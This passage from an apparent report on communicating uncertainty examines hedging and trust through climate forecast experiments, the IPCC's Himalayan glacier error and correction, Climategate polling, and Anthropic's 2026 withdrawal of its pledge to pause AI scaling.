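Howe found that a range raised trust, but none of the ranges in the British or twelve-country experiments raised trust in the source. Howe suggests that people do not expect forecasts to be exact. Someone who hears that tomorrow's high will be 67°F already assumes it could be a few degrees off, so a scientist who admits the same about a sea-level forecast sounds credible. But when Kerr and colleagues put a range on a forecast of COVID-19 deaths, it did not affect trust in the source. The wording may have mattered too. Kerr's range was in brackets after the number, where many readers seem to have paid it little attention, while Howe's had its own sentence in everyday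 language.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. If the researchers split the sample evenly among the three forecasts, each forecast would have had about 390 readers, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 7 points. A true gain of two or three points would fit the data.

The range may have made the problem seem more serious because it mentioned 7 feet. Anyone who believed the highest number, as many of Johnson and Slovic's respondents said they would, pictured almost twice the rise that the scientists thought most likely.

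### Uncertainty without limits

A range expresses bounded uncertainty because it shows readers how wrong the estimate could plausibly be, while the storm statement is open-ended. Howe concludes that scientists might highlight uncertainty with predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming people with factors that nobody can quantify.

The experiment supports this advice less firmly than it seems to. Besides admitting ignorance, the storm statement introduced a new danger and made the message longer. Some readers may have trusted the scientists less because the extra danger sounded like exaggeration. To isolate the effect of open-endedness, the researchers would have needed a version with the same storms and a number for the damage.

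Following the advice could also leave people worse off. A family buying a house on the coast needs to know about storm surge at least as much as about average sea-level rise, because a storm could flood the house decades before the average rise does. If scientists leave out storm surge to protect their credibility, the family will trust a forecast that omits the most immediate threat.

The dam company's long warning has the same structure as Howe's least trusted message. It gives a range, "between 1% and 4%", and then mentions a section of the dam that the range may not cover properly. Howe's results suggest that mentioning the broken instruments could cancel any trust gained by giving the range. But the company says why it lacks the readings and when it will have them, whereas the storm statement mentioned only unpredictability. Galvão and Mitchell's caveat about GDP, which also gave a reason,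 did not lower trust in the source.

Scientists can often put partial limits on an open-ended danger. For example, if they cannot predict how much worse storms will get, they can at least say how high the water came in the worst storm on record.

How scientists describe the source of a range also matters. Benjamin and Budescu (2018) explain in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* that climate projections disagree because the models behind them differ in structure and starting assumptions. A scientist could therefore report the same uncertainty about sea-level rise as imprecision ("between 1 and 7 feet") or as a dispute ("one model predicts 1 foot and another predicts 7"). Mainous and colleagues found a link between expert conflict and distrust, which is some reason to expect the second wording to earn less trust. However, their evidence comes from a survey about cancer information,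 not an experiment on sea-level projections.

### Words with fixed probabilities

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations' weather and environment agencies set up in 1988, has tried to solve the problem of vague hedges by defining them. More than a thousand volunteer scientists review published research for its reports, and member governments approve the summaries line by line. When its authors use the following terms, each one stands for a range of probability:

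| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | above 99% |
| Extremely likely | above 95% |
| Very likely | above 90% |
| Likely | above 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | below 33% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% |

Scientists who use a scale like this should expect to be wrong at a known rate. If a report contains 20 independent conclusions, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If one turns out to be wrong, a newspaper could easily report it as a mistake, even though the scientists gave the correct probability.

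Readers also have to know what the panel's probability terms mean. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each term conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the panel's definitions. They also varied widely, partly in line with people's views on global warming. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* and again found that answers shifted towards 50%.

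This distortion can change a decision. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% puts the chance that the scientists are wrong at 30%, when they meant less than 10%. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 30% will worry too much about a remote danger.

Both studies also tested printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". This brought people's estimates closer to the official meanings and helped them tell the terms apart. In the 2009 study, the numbers helped regardless of people's views on the environment.

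The experiments on verbal and numeric uncertainty did not include precise words, and the IPCC's terms are the nearest real example of them. But the terms are precise only to people who have seen the definitions, and Budescu's experiments tested whether people understood the terms, not whether they trusted the scientists. An organization that adopts a scale like this should print the number beside the term every time, because few readers will look up a table.

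A defined scale also can't make a poor judgment into a good one. An outside review, the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), found that the panel's three working groups had each used a different system in 2007:

| Working group | Main scale | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| I, physical science | Likelihood | "Extremely likely" means a chance above 95% |
| II, impacts | Confidence | "High confidence" means about 8 chances in 10 of being right |
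| III, reducing emissions | Level of understanding | Describes the amount of evidence and of expert agreement, without numbers |

Working Group II had reported high confidence in some statements that had little evidence and in others that were too vague to refute. "Climate change will affect farming in Africa" (an invented example) would earn a very high confidence rating but would not help a farmer. The reviewers recommended giving probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and saying whether each probability came from measurements, models or expert judgment. Osman and colleagues made a similar complaint about EFSA's uncertainty ratings.

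### The year 2035

The worst rating was in Working Group II's chapter on Asia, which stated that, if current trends continued, the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "and perhaps sooner is very high". According to the next sentence, their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

Even a non-expert can see that something is wrong here, because glaciers that have disappeared cannot cover 100,000 square kilometres. The starting figure of 500,000 square kilometres is also impossible. The same section of IPCC (2007) opens by putting the glaciers' area at about three million hectares, or 30,000 square kilometres, which is about a seventeenth of that figure.

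Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Drilling Down*, traced both sentences to their sources:

| Date | Publication | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | A paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov | All glaciers outside the polar regions will shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 km² by 2350 |
| April 1999 | *Down to Earth*, an Indian environmental magazine | The Himalayan glaciers will shrink by that amount by 2035 and will very probably vanish by then |
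| 1999 | *New Scientist* | Repeats 2035, which it attributes to the glaciologist Syed Hasnain |
| 2005 | A report by the conservation group WWF | Cites *New Scientist* |
| 2007 | The IPCC's Asia chapter | Repeats *Down to Earth* almost word for word, but cites WWF |

The magazine had changed 2350 to 2035 and applied a worldwide figure to the Himalayas alone. It attributed the claim that the glaciers would vanish to an unpublished report by a scientific commission, but the report contains nothing like the quotation.

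An arithmetic mistake shows that the IPCC took its text from the magazine, although it cited WWF. The Pindari Glacier retreated 2,840 metres between 1845 and 1966. That is about 23 metres a year over 121 years, but the magazine divided by 21 and got 135. The IPCC's table contains the same wrong figure, and WWF's has the right one. Banerjee and Collins suspect that an author pasted in the magazine's text as working notes, and that someone added the WWF citation later, after a reviewer complained that the section had only one reference.

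The authors also hedged the paragraph without checking it. They inserted "likely" before "shrink" when the Japanese government questioned the probability of the melting. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a chance above 66%, but nothing suggests that anyone had estimated the chance. The authors left "likelihood ... is very high" in the first sentence, although it is not a term on the scale. The *New York Times* misquoted it as "very likely", and the *Sunday Times* took it to mean more than 90%. Banerjee and Collins blame the newspapers, but hardly any reader could know that "very likely" has an official definition and "likelihood ... is very high" doesn't.

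### Why the reviewers' objections did not help

The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments, so the InterAcademy Council could see how the mistake got through review. Six experts reviewed the section's first draft, and none criticized it. On the second draft, the ecologist David Saltz wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors noted that they had "missed to clarify this one" and changed nothing. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University pointed to research showing that some large glaciers in the region were growing. The authors replied that they could not get hold of the papers.

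The Indian government objected to a version of the claim in the draft summary for policymakers, calling it "a very drastic conclusion" that should be given a reference or removed. The authors removed the boxed text from the summary, but the claim stayed in the chapter. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist who worked on another part of the same report, says he warned the IPCC in 2006.

The number of review comments probably hid the error. The Asia chapter drew 1,553 comments over two drafts, and its authors had a tight schedule for answering them all. The reviewers proposed that editors pick out the most serious objections and require detailed replies only to those.

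The report's length may also have made readers less likely to check the claim. Working Group II's volume runs to 938 pages, and the claim was in print for nearly three years before the IPCC withdrew its support. Journalists who quoted 2035 may have followed the rule that length implies strength, and could reasonably have assumed that someone had checked the date, since so many scientists had worked on the volume.

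### A correction that did not mention the date

News of the mistake spread in December 2009, and the IPCC (2010) responded on 20 January. The panel's leaders began by quoting their general conclusion about mountain glaciers, which they called "robust, appropriate, and entirely consistent with the underlying science". They then wrote that a paragraph in the 938-page volume "refers to poorly substantiated estimates" of how fast the Himalayan glaciers were retreating and when they would disappear. They regretted "the poor application of well-established IPCC procedures in this instance".

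The statement does not mention 2035 or give a corrected date. Someone who had seen 2035 in a headline could not tell from the statement whether the date was wrong or just poorly sourced. Skeptical Science, a website that answers arguments against climate science, notes that the outside review criticized the IPCC for taking more than a month to respond and for not explicitly acknowledging the error even then.

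A plain correction would have taken fewer than 50 words: "In 2007 we wrote that Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035. That date was wrong, and we withdraw it. It came from a source we failed to check. We still expect the glaciers to lose ice faster during this century." The IPCC's leaders had a good reason to reassure people about the broader conclusion, because it was right and critics were using the mistake to attack it. But they did so before admitting the mistake, which makes the statement read like a defence.

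Corrections also need to reach people who find the old text. In February 2010, Banerjee and Collins could still download the section with no sign of the error. The online version now links to the IPCC's *Errata* page, which opens with the January statement.

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to carry out the outside review. Its committee reported in August that the IPCC's process had been successful overall, but that the IPCC needed to answer criticism faster and enforce its own rules. Harold Shapiro, the committee's chair, told reporters that the glacier error "did dent the credibility of the process", according to The Independent.

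### Errors and new evidence

The IPCC (2011) adopted a formal procedure for handling errors in May 2011 and amended it in 2013. It covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote. Nobody can use it to add later research, revise a projection that new measurements have overturned, or reopen a difference of opinion. The glacier date qualifies because Kotlyakov's paper was already available in 2007.

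This distinction would help any organization that revises its figures. If new instruments lead the dam company to raise its risk estimate from 2% to 3%, its engineers were not wrong to publish 2%. But if they copied the 2% from a report on a different dam, publishing it was a mistake, and calling the change "an update" would be misleading. The CDC's return to masks in July 2021 was mostly a response to new evidence, though many people took it for the correction of a mistake.

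Anyone can report an alleged error to the IPCC's secretariat, which logs it and passes it to the scientists currently in charge of the relevant working group. If they find the claim worth pursuing, they consult the original authors. If the authors agree there is an error, they write a correction, which the working group's elected leaders approve. If the authors disagree, the case goes to a small review group and then, if necessary, to a committee of at least three independent experts. If the dispute is still unresolved, the IPCC posts a "Contested Erratum" explaining it.

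The IPCC's procedure for disputed corrections is fair to authors but slow. It allows two months each to appoint a review group, receive its answer, appoint a committee and receive its proposal. A contested correction could therefore take eight months before anyone starts to write it, and by then most people would have stopped following the story. The IPCC must publish the correction but doesn't have to explain it, though its latest fact sheet says it "may" also post a short explanatory statement (IPCC, 2024). An organization that wants to keep the public's trust needs something faster for the first few days, even if it can only say that it is checking a particular number.

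### The leaked emails

The glacier mistake became news just after the "Climategate" scandal, which makes its effect on public trust hard to isolate. In November 2009 hackers released more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in Britain. Some contained angry attacks on critics, and sceptics claimed that the emails showed scientists manipulating data. *Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, reports that several investigations found no support for that claim.

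The emails threatened trust in the scientists' honesty, while the mistaken glacier date mainly threatened trust in their competence, because it suggested that they did not check their work.

Krosnick's team at Stanford had been asking Americans about climate scientists for several years. The table shows the share who trusted scientists at least a moderate amount on the environment, and the share who thought the world had probably been warming. The 2008 and 2009 figures come from *Majority of Americans continue to believe that global warming is real* (Shwartz, 2010), and the 2007 and 2010 figures come from *Large majority of Americans still believe in global warming, Stanford poll finds* (2010).

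| Survey | Trusted scientists | Thought the world was warming |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 72% | – |
| 2007 | – | 84% |
| 2008 | 68% | 80% |
| 17–29 November 2009 | 70% | 75% |
| June 2010 | 71% | 74% |
| 2020 | 74% | – |

Trust in the claim fell while trust in the source held steady. Krosnick attributes the fall in belief to people who already distrusted scientists and had noticed unusually cool weather.

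Krosnick also concluded from the November 2009 survey that the emails had "no meaningful impact" on confidence in scientists. That was premature because the story broke during the interviews, so some respondents could not have heard of it. The June 2010 survey is better evidence because it came after both scandals. Each survey had about 1,000 respondents, so the margin of error on a change between them is about 4 points. The move from 70% to 71% is therefore compatible with a real drop of 3 points, but not with a large one.

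*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and found significant falls in belief in climate change, concern about its risks and trust in scientists. It concluded that the Climategate emails had a significant effect on both belief and trust. Trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, and Americans overall still trusted scientists more than any other source of information on global warming.

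The two teams may have measured different things. Stanford's table would still count someone as trusting scientists if their trust fell from "a lot" to "a moderate amount", so it could miss a real loss. Leiserowitz and colleagues also consider other causes for the declines they found, including the recession, a new government and an abnormal winter. Americans' trust in other institutions was falling at about the same time, and the climate emails cannot explain that decline.

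### How much damage the glacier error did

Stanford's June 2010 survey asked about the two scandals separately, and the answers suggest that few people had followed either:

| | Emails | IPCC errors |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard or read something about it | about 33% | about 25% |
| Of those, remembered no details | 71% | 81% |
| Had heard of it and concluded that the scientists (or the IPCC's reports) should not be trusted | 9% | 13% |

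Fewer people had heard of the IPCC's errors than of the emails, but about half of those who had (13 out of 25) said that the reports should not be trusted. Only about a quarter of those who had heard of the emails (9 out of 33) said the same of the scientists. People may find it easier to distrust a document than a whole profession. Or those who noticed a story about errors in a UN report may already have disliked the IPCC.

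Americans' poor recall of the errors gives some support to the second explanation. Only about 5% had heard of the errors and could recall any detail (19% of 25%), so at least 8% distrusted the reports because of mistakes they could not describe. A better correction from the IPCC would probably not have changed their minds. It might have mattered more to officials in South Asia who could use the date to plan for water shortages, but no pollster asked them.

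Online searches also point to a short-lived effect. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith analysed how often people searched for terms that suggest scepticism about climate change. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) reports that both scandals set off bursts of searching that faded within months, and that people searched more in the year before the scandals than in the year after. Searches measure curiosity, though, and someone who has decided that the IPCC is unreliable has no reason to keep looking it up.

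## Anthropic's 2026 change to its safety policy

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, withdrew one of its best-known promises. An organization decides whether to keep, break or withdraw its own promises, whereas measurements can prove a forecast wrong, as they did the IPCC's glacier date.

### From a promise to pause to a list of goals

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for preventing catastrophes such as someone using AI to make a biological weapon. If a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a particular way, Anthropic had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Level 3, for example, includes security measures against model theft and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training stronger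 models or hold back their release.

Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the 2023 promise and the exception Anthropic added in 2024 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The later wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), versions 3.0 (as of 24 February) and 3.4 (as of 8 July).

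| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | If safety procedures fall behind, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | If a rival reaches a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards, "Anthropic might lower its Required Safeguards" |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | On the strictest safeguards, now recommendations for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
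| 3.4 (July 2026) | Where the policy does not require a delay, "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" |

The 2023 promise was slightly less firm than the first row suggests. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a softer sentence from the original policy, in which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". The policy also made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened that exception considerably. Anthropic could use it whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without matching safeguards, provided that Anthropic admitted the danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

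Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over every competitor in building an extremely capable model, or if all its serious competitors can show that their own models are safe. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals fell short, whereas now it starts from looser ones and will tighten them if rivals tighten theirs or if it is clearly ahead. Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place.

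In return, Anthropic promised to be more open. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report that covers some unreleased models as well as public ones. It will also keep a public Roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress.

### An announcement without the word "pause"

Anthropic's (2026) announcement explaining the new version is about 2,230 words long, roughly 25 times as long as the hedged vaccine announcement in Batteux's experiment. It does not contain the word "pause."

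Anthropic comes closest to stating the change about 1,500 words in, where it writes that it aims to adopt "more realistic unilateral commitments". Further down, it uses the phrase "Rather than being hard commitments" to introduce the Roadmap goals, but those goals are new, so readers can't learn from the phrase that an older commitment has gone. Anthropic does mention that it once hoped to treat safeguards as "requirements for launching (and training) new models". A careful reader could work out that missing safeguards would have stopped a launch, but would have to guess that this no longer applies.

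The policy is plainer than the announcement. Its introduction acknowledges a change from the previous version, and the phrase "cannot commit" is hard to misread. The clearest statement came from Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and defended it in a detailed blog post. Williams and Freund quote him as calling the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in the new version. Someone who read only the announcement would therefore have missed the main point of the change, which was in the blog post.

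Anthropic could have announced the change in 46 words: "In 2023 we promised to pause training or release if our safeguards fell behind our models. We are withdrawing that promise. We doubt that we could meet the strictest requirements alone, and we think that pausing while rivals carried on would make the world less safe."

The announcement gives three reasons:

- Tests of dangerous abilities are ambiguous. Claude passes most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that it is high either.
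- Governments have moved slowly, and US politics has turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

The announcement describes other companies as copying Anthropic's policy but never mentions that Anthropic might fall behind them. The policy itself says the change was "driven by a collective action problem", in which the least careful companies would set the pace if one careful company paused while others carried on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME the same reason, saying competitors were "blazing ahead".

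When Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed the biological threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. A company can therefore be cautious when tests are ambiguous, but ambiguous tests make it harder to persuade other companies and governments to be cautious too. This matters to the pause promise mainly because pausing alone is expensive. An explanation that omits the expense has a gap and will look evasive to anyone who notices it.

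Some hedges in the announcement describe what Anthropic doesn't know. For instance, it explains that a large laboratory trial left the biological risk unclear, partly because stronger models had come out before the trial ended. This is a discourse-based hedge with a reason, like those that raised trust in scientists in Jensen's first study. Other hedges describe what Anthropic will do, and they weaken its promises. It "aims" to adopt new commitments, and it describes its goals as "ambitious, yet achievable".

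### Headlines and the longer defence

Journalists supplied the missing one-sentence summary of the change. TIME reported, according to Mowshowitz, that Anthropic was "dropping the central pledge of its flagship safety policy", and the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that it "Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* opened by reporting that the company had "dropped its pledge to pause development". PC Gamer's headline gave both the change and the reason involving rivals in 21 words.

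The headlines also left out the exception in the old policy, the safeguards that stayed in place and the new reports. Mowshowitz thinks the *Journal*'s version oversimplified but "doesn't seem wrong". Kaplan told TIME, "I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn." Someone following the story that day could have read that Anthropic had dropped its main promise, that it had not made a U-turn, and that it had adopted more realistic commitments.

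Karnofsky's defence was much longer than the announcement and more candid. He argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to mislead itself. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so employees had an incentive to conclude that it had not. He also argued that a company cannot know years in advance which rules will be wise, and that a badly chosen rule may do harm. Mowshowitz summarised this less kindly, as a claim that binding commitments are bad because you might regret them later.

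Anthropic's later revisions support both men. The company redefined its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in version 3.0, adjusted the definition in April, and revised it again in July, when it admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". These changes are good evidence that companies find such thresholds hard to define, and also evidence that a company can keep moving a threshold as its models approach it.

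### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund, who at first disliked the change and later thought better of it, set out three options that Anthropic had:

| Option | Their objection |
|---|---|
| Keep the promise and actually pause | Anthropic would fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research |
| Keep the promise and use the exception when the time came | Anthropic would be tempted to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot |
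| Drop the promise, explain why and add other measures | People may lose trust, and rivals may copy the weaker rules |

They prefer the last option because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than keep a promise it will not act on, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, such a release would have been an obvious breach and could have led to public scrutiny or new regulation. If Anthropic instead admits the danger in a Risk Report and justifies the release anyway, it will not cause the same alarm. They also say that Anthropic mostly assesses itself, and that if it believes only strong regulation can solve the problem, it should push harder for it.

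Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change early, before it had to pause, but says it still broke a promise people had relied on. His best evidence is what employees said about the old policy. When an online critic said the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes". After version 3.0, Hubinger explained that he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that they would never move.

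Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where much of this argument took place, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast. He is relying on his memory of private conversations, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, partly confirms his account. Thomas wrote that many employees in 2023 and 2024, himself included, had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the new policy reflects, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". He also conceded that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. Because an employee gains little from admitting this, it is stronger evidence than either side's arguments.

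Some people doubted the promise even before Anthropic withdrew it. An earlier LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, argued that the old policy never strictly required a pause and that the company's presentation of it was misleading in practice. Some critics think Anthropic was right to withdraw the promise. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic should never have published it, but he also argued that anyone who breaks promises should be held accountable.

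### Complaints about wording and complaints about substance

If people distrusted Anthropic because its explanation was long or vague, a better text would have helped. Most of the complaints were about something else:

| Complaint | Made by | Would a plainer announcement have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| People joined or supported Anthropic because of the promise | Habryka, Mowshowitz | No |
| Anthropic is now likelier to release a dangerous model | Williams and Freund | No |
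| Rivals may weaken their own policies | Williams and Freund, Mowshowitz | No |
| The early policy left unclear what a "commitment" was | Thomas | No, but a plainer policy in 2023 would have |
| Anthropic's leaders have not said loudly enough that competition is making them take risks | Mowshowitz | Partly |

None of the critics Mowshowitz quotes complained that the announcement was too long. Several read the policy closely and replied at length, so they resemble Petty and Cacioppo's involved students, who judged arguments on their merits. A shorter text would have changed little for them. Stating the change in the first paragraph might have removed some irritation, but they already knew what had changed.

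The most damaging vagueness came before the 2026 change, when employees repeated Anthropic's promise without its conditions. The old policy allowed Anthropic to revise its rules and, from 2024, to relax them if rivals did not follow. People repeated Fauci's early remarks about masks without their qualifications in much the same way.

All of these critics were specialists, and no pollster seems to have asked the general public about the change. The visible reaction therefore shows how trust changed among people who had followed the policy for years and had in some cases made career decisions because of it. Most other people had probably never heard of the promise. Few Americans had even heard of the IPCC's errors, which newspapers around the world had covered. Losing specialists' trust can still be serious for Anthropic, because it hires from this group. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic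 hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that in November the company faced mounting criticism from an AI safety community "it once counted as its closest ally".

### Hedging a fact and hedging a promise

The experiments on ranges and caveats tested statements of fact. Suppose the dam company also promises, "We will lower the reservoir if the risk rises above 3%." Adding "range between 1% and 4%" to the risk figure gives residents useful information. Changing the promise to "We aim to lower the reservoir where practical" removes a commitment they could have planned around. Residents who then trust the company less may have understood that it is promising less.

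The finding that a range hardly lowers trust in the source does not show that a company can safely soften its commitments, because none of the hedging experiments covered earlier tested a commitment. The closest parallel is the hedged vaccine announcement, which kept more trust once the facts contradicted it. By that logic, Anthropic might have lost less trust in 2026 if it had written in 2023, "We will pause only as long as our rivals accept similar limits." Mowshowitz likewise argues that a company should say so when its commitment depends on what others do. But the conditional promise would have impressed fewer people in 2023, and some of the employees and supporters Anthropic won with the firmer one might have gone elsewhere.

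Facts and promises overlap when a promise depends on a measurement. If the estimated risk is 1% to 4%, nobody can tell whether it has passed 3%. Anthropic had the same kind of problem with its biological tests. The dam company could instead promise to lower the reservoir if the top of the range passes 3%. It would then act more often than necessary, but residents could check whether it had kept its promise.

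Promises differ a good deal in how easily outsiders can check them:

| Promise | Who can tell whether Anthropic has kept it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Anyone |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Mainly Anthropic, since it ran the tests |
| Delay if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up (2026) | Mainly Anthropic, since it judges the evidence |

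By this standard the new policy has one advantage, because its firmest promises are the easiest for outsiders to check. Those promises are also the cheapest to keep, since publishing a report costs a company far less than leaving a finished model unreleased.

### Failures of competence and failures of honesty

Psychologists studying trust repair have found that the best response to an accusation depends on whether it concerns competence or honesty. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues asked people to judge a job applicant whom a former employer had accused of filing an incorrect tax return. The employer said in some versions that she did not know the tax rules, and in others that she had broken them on purpose. Apologizing restored trust better than denial in the competence case, but denial worked better in the honesty case. A plausible explanation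 is that people learn little about someone's ability from one mistake, since good accountants make mistakes, but a lot about someone's character from one admitted fraud. Denial backfired when evidence of guilt turned up later.

Anthropic's defenders describe a failure of competence. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, wrote that "We misjudged what the environment would look like". The announcement has the same tone, offering an "honest assessment" that some hopes did not work out, but it contains no apology. Critics describe a failure of honesty, in which the company benefited from a promise that its leaders did not regard as binding. Kaplan's denial of a U-turn fits neither account well, because it does not admit a misjudgment and readers can compare it with the published words "we commit to pause".

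The distinction also affects how easily trust comes back. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people play several rounds of a game in which they could entrust money to a partner. Trust recovered when a partner behaved badly and then behaved well for a while. If the partner had also deceived them, trust never recovered fully, even after an apology and a run of good behaviour. If Anthropic behaves well for a few years, people who think it misjudged the politics may trust it again, but people who believe it misled them may not.

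In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz asked Americans about an imaginary president who threatened to use military force and then backed down. Respondents disapproved less if the president explained that new information had changed the decision. Readers of Anthropic's announcement would therefore want to know which of the company's reasons were new.

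The ambiguity of the tests was a new reason for the change, because Anthropic discovered it by running them. The political climate had also changed since 2023. But Anthropic writes that it recognized from the start that some later safeguards would be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve. Competition from rivals, a reason Anthropic did not state, was the least new, since critics had predicted for years that it would wear down such promises.

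A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that someone is 70% sure that Anthropic is a reliable company. A reliable company would withdraw a promise like this 10% of the time, and an unreliable one 80% of the time. After the withdrawal, the chance that Anthropic is reliable is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 23\%$$

If circumstances changed so much that even a reliable company would withdraw the promise half the time, the same formula puts trust at 0.35/0.59, or about 59%. Trust falls either way, but far less if circumstances really have changed. Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and its critics is about which of these numbers applies.

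The comparison with presidents is loose. Levendusky and Horowitz measured approval rather than trust. Also, a president's threat is aimed at a foreign country but judged by the public at home, whereas Anthropic made its promise to the same people who are now judging it.

### What Anthropic did afterwards

Williams and Freund expect trust to depend on whether Anthropic follows through on its new policy. The early record is fairly good. One Roadmap goal from February 2026 was to build a method for finding weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards that worked at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this by 1 January 2027, and it finished on 6 October 2026, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result. The hedge indicated how hard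 the goal was and meant that missing it would not have broken a promise.

On 2 April 2026, a day after Mowshowitz published his criticism, Anthropic added a sentence about considering a pause even where the policy does not require one. Anthropic called this mostly a clarification. Mowshowitz had written that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, he would publicly admit he had been wrong about the company.

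A partial test came in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). He wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

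Anthropic therefore did something close to what its old promise would have required, without a binding promise to do so. Karnofsky's supporters can say that flexible rules still produce caution. Critics can reply that if Anthropic could delay on its own in November, it may have been able to keep its promise to do so in February. A six-week delay can't settle this, because the old policy could have required a much longer one. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which suggests investors did not expect the delay to do much harm, though share prices also respond to other things.

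Amodei (2026) has not returned to the old promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down instead. He adds that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". Outsiders cannot check that commitment, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

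## What the experiments show when pooled

Nobody tested two wordings of Anthropic's announcement on randomly chosen readers, so the reaction to it cannot show how hedging affects trust in general. A single experiment cannot show this either, because hedging raised trust in some experiments, lowered it in others and made no difference in many. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, and two teams have each published one on stated uncertainty.

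### Twenty-eight experiments on trust in the source

Both teams used the random-effects method, which gives each experiment's effect size a weight before averaging:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{\sum w_i d_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

Here *v* measures how much a result could vary by chance, and it shrinks as samples grow, while τ² measures how much the true effect differs between settings. Suppose a study with 100 people per group finds *d* = −0.3 for hedging, and a study with 1,000 per group finds 0. If hedging has the same effect everywhere (τ² = 0), the large study counts ten times as much as the small one, and the average is −0.03. If the true effects vary moderately (τ² = 0.02), the large study counts less than twice as much, and the average is −0.11. When effects vary, the average is the middle of a spread, and hedging may help in some settings and hurt in others.

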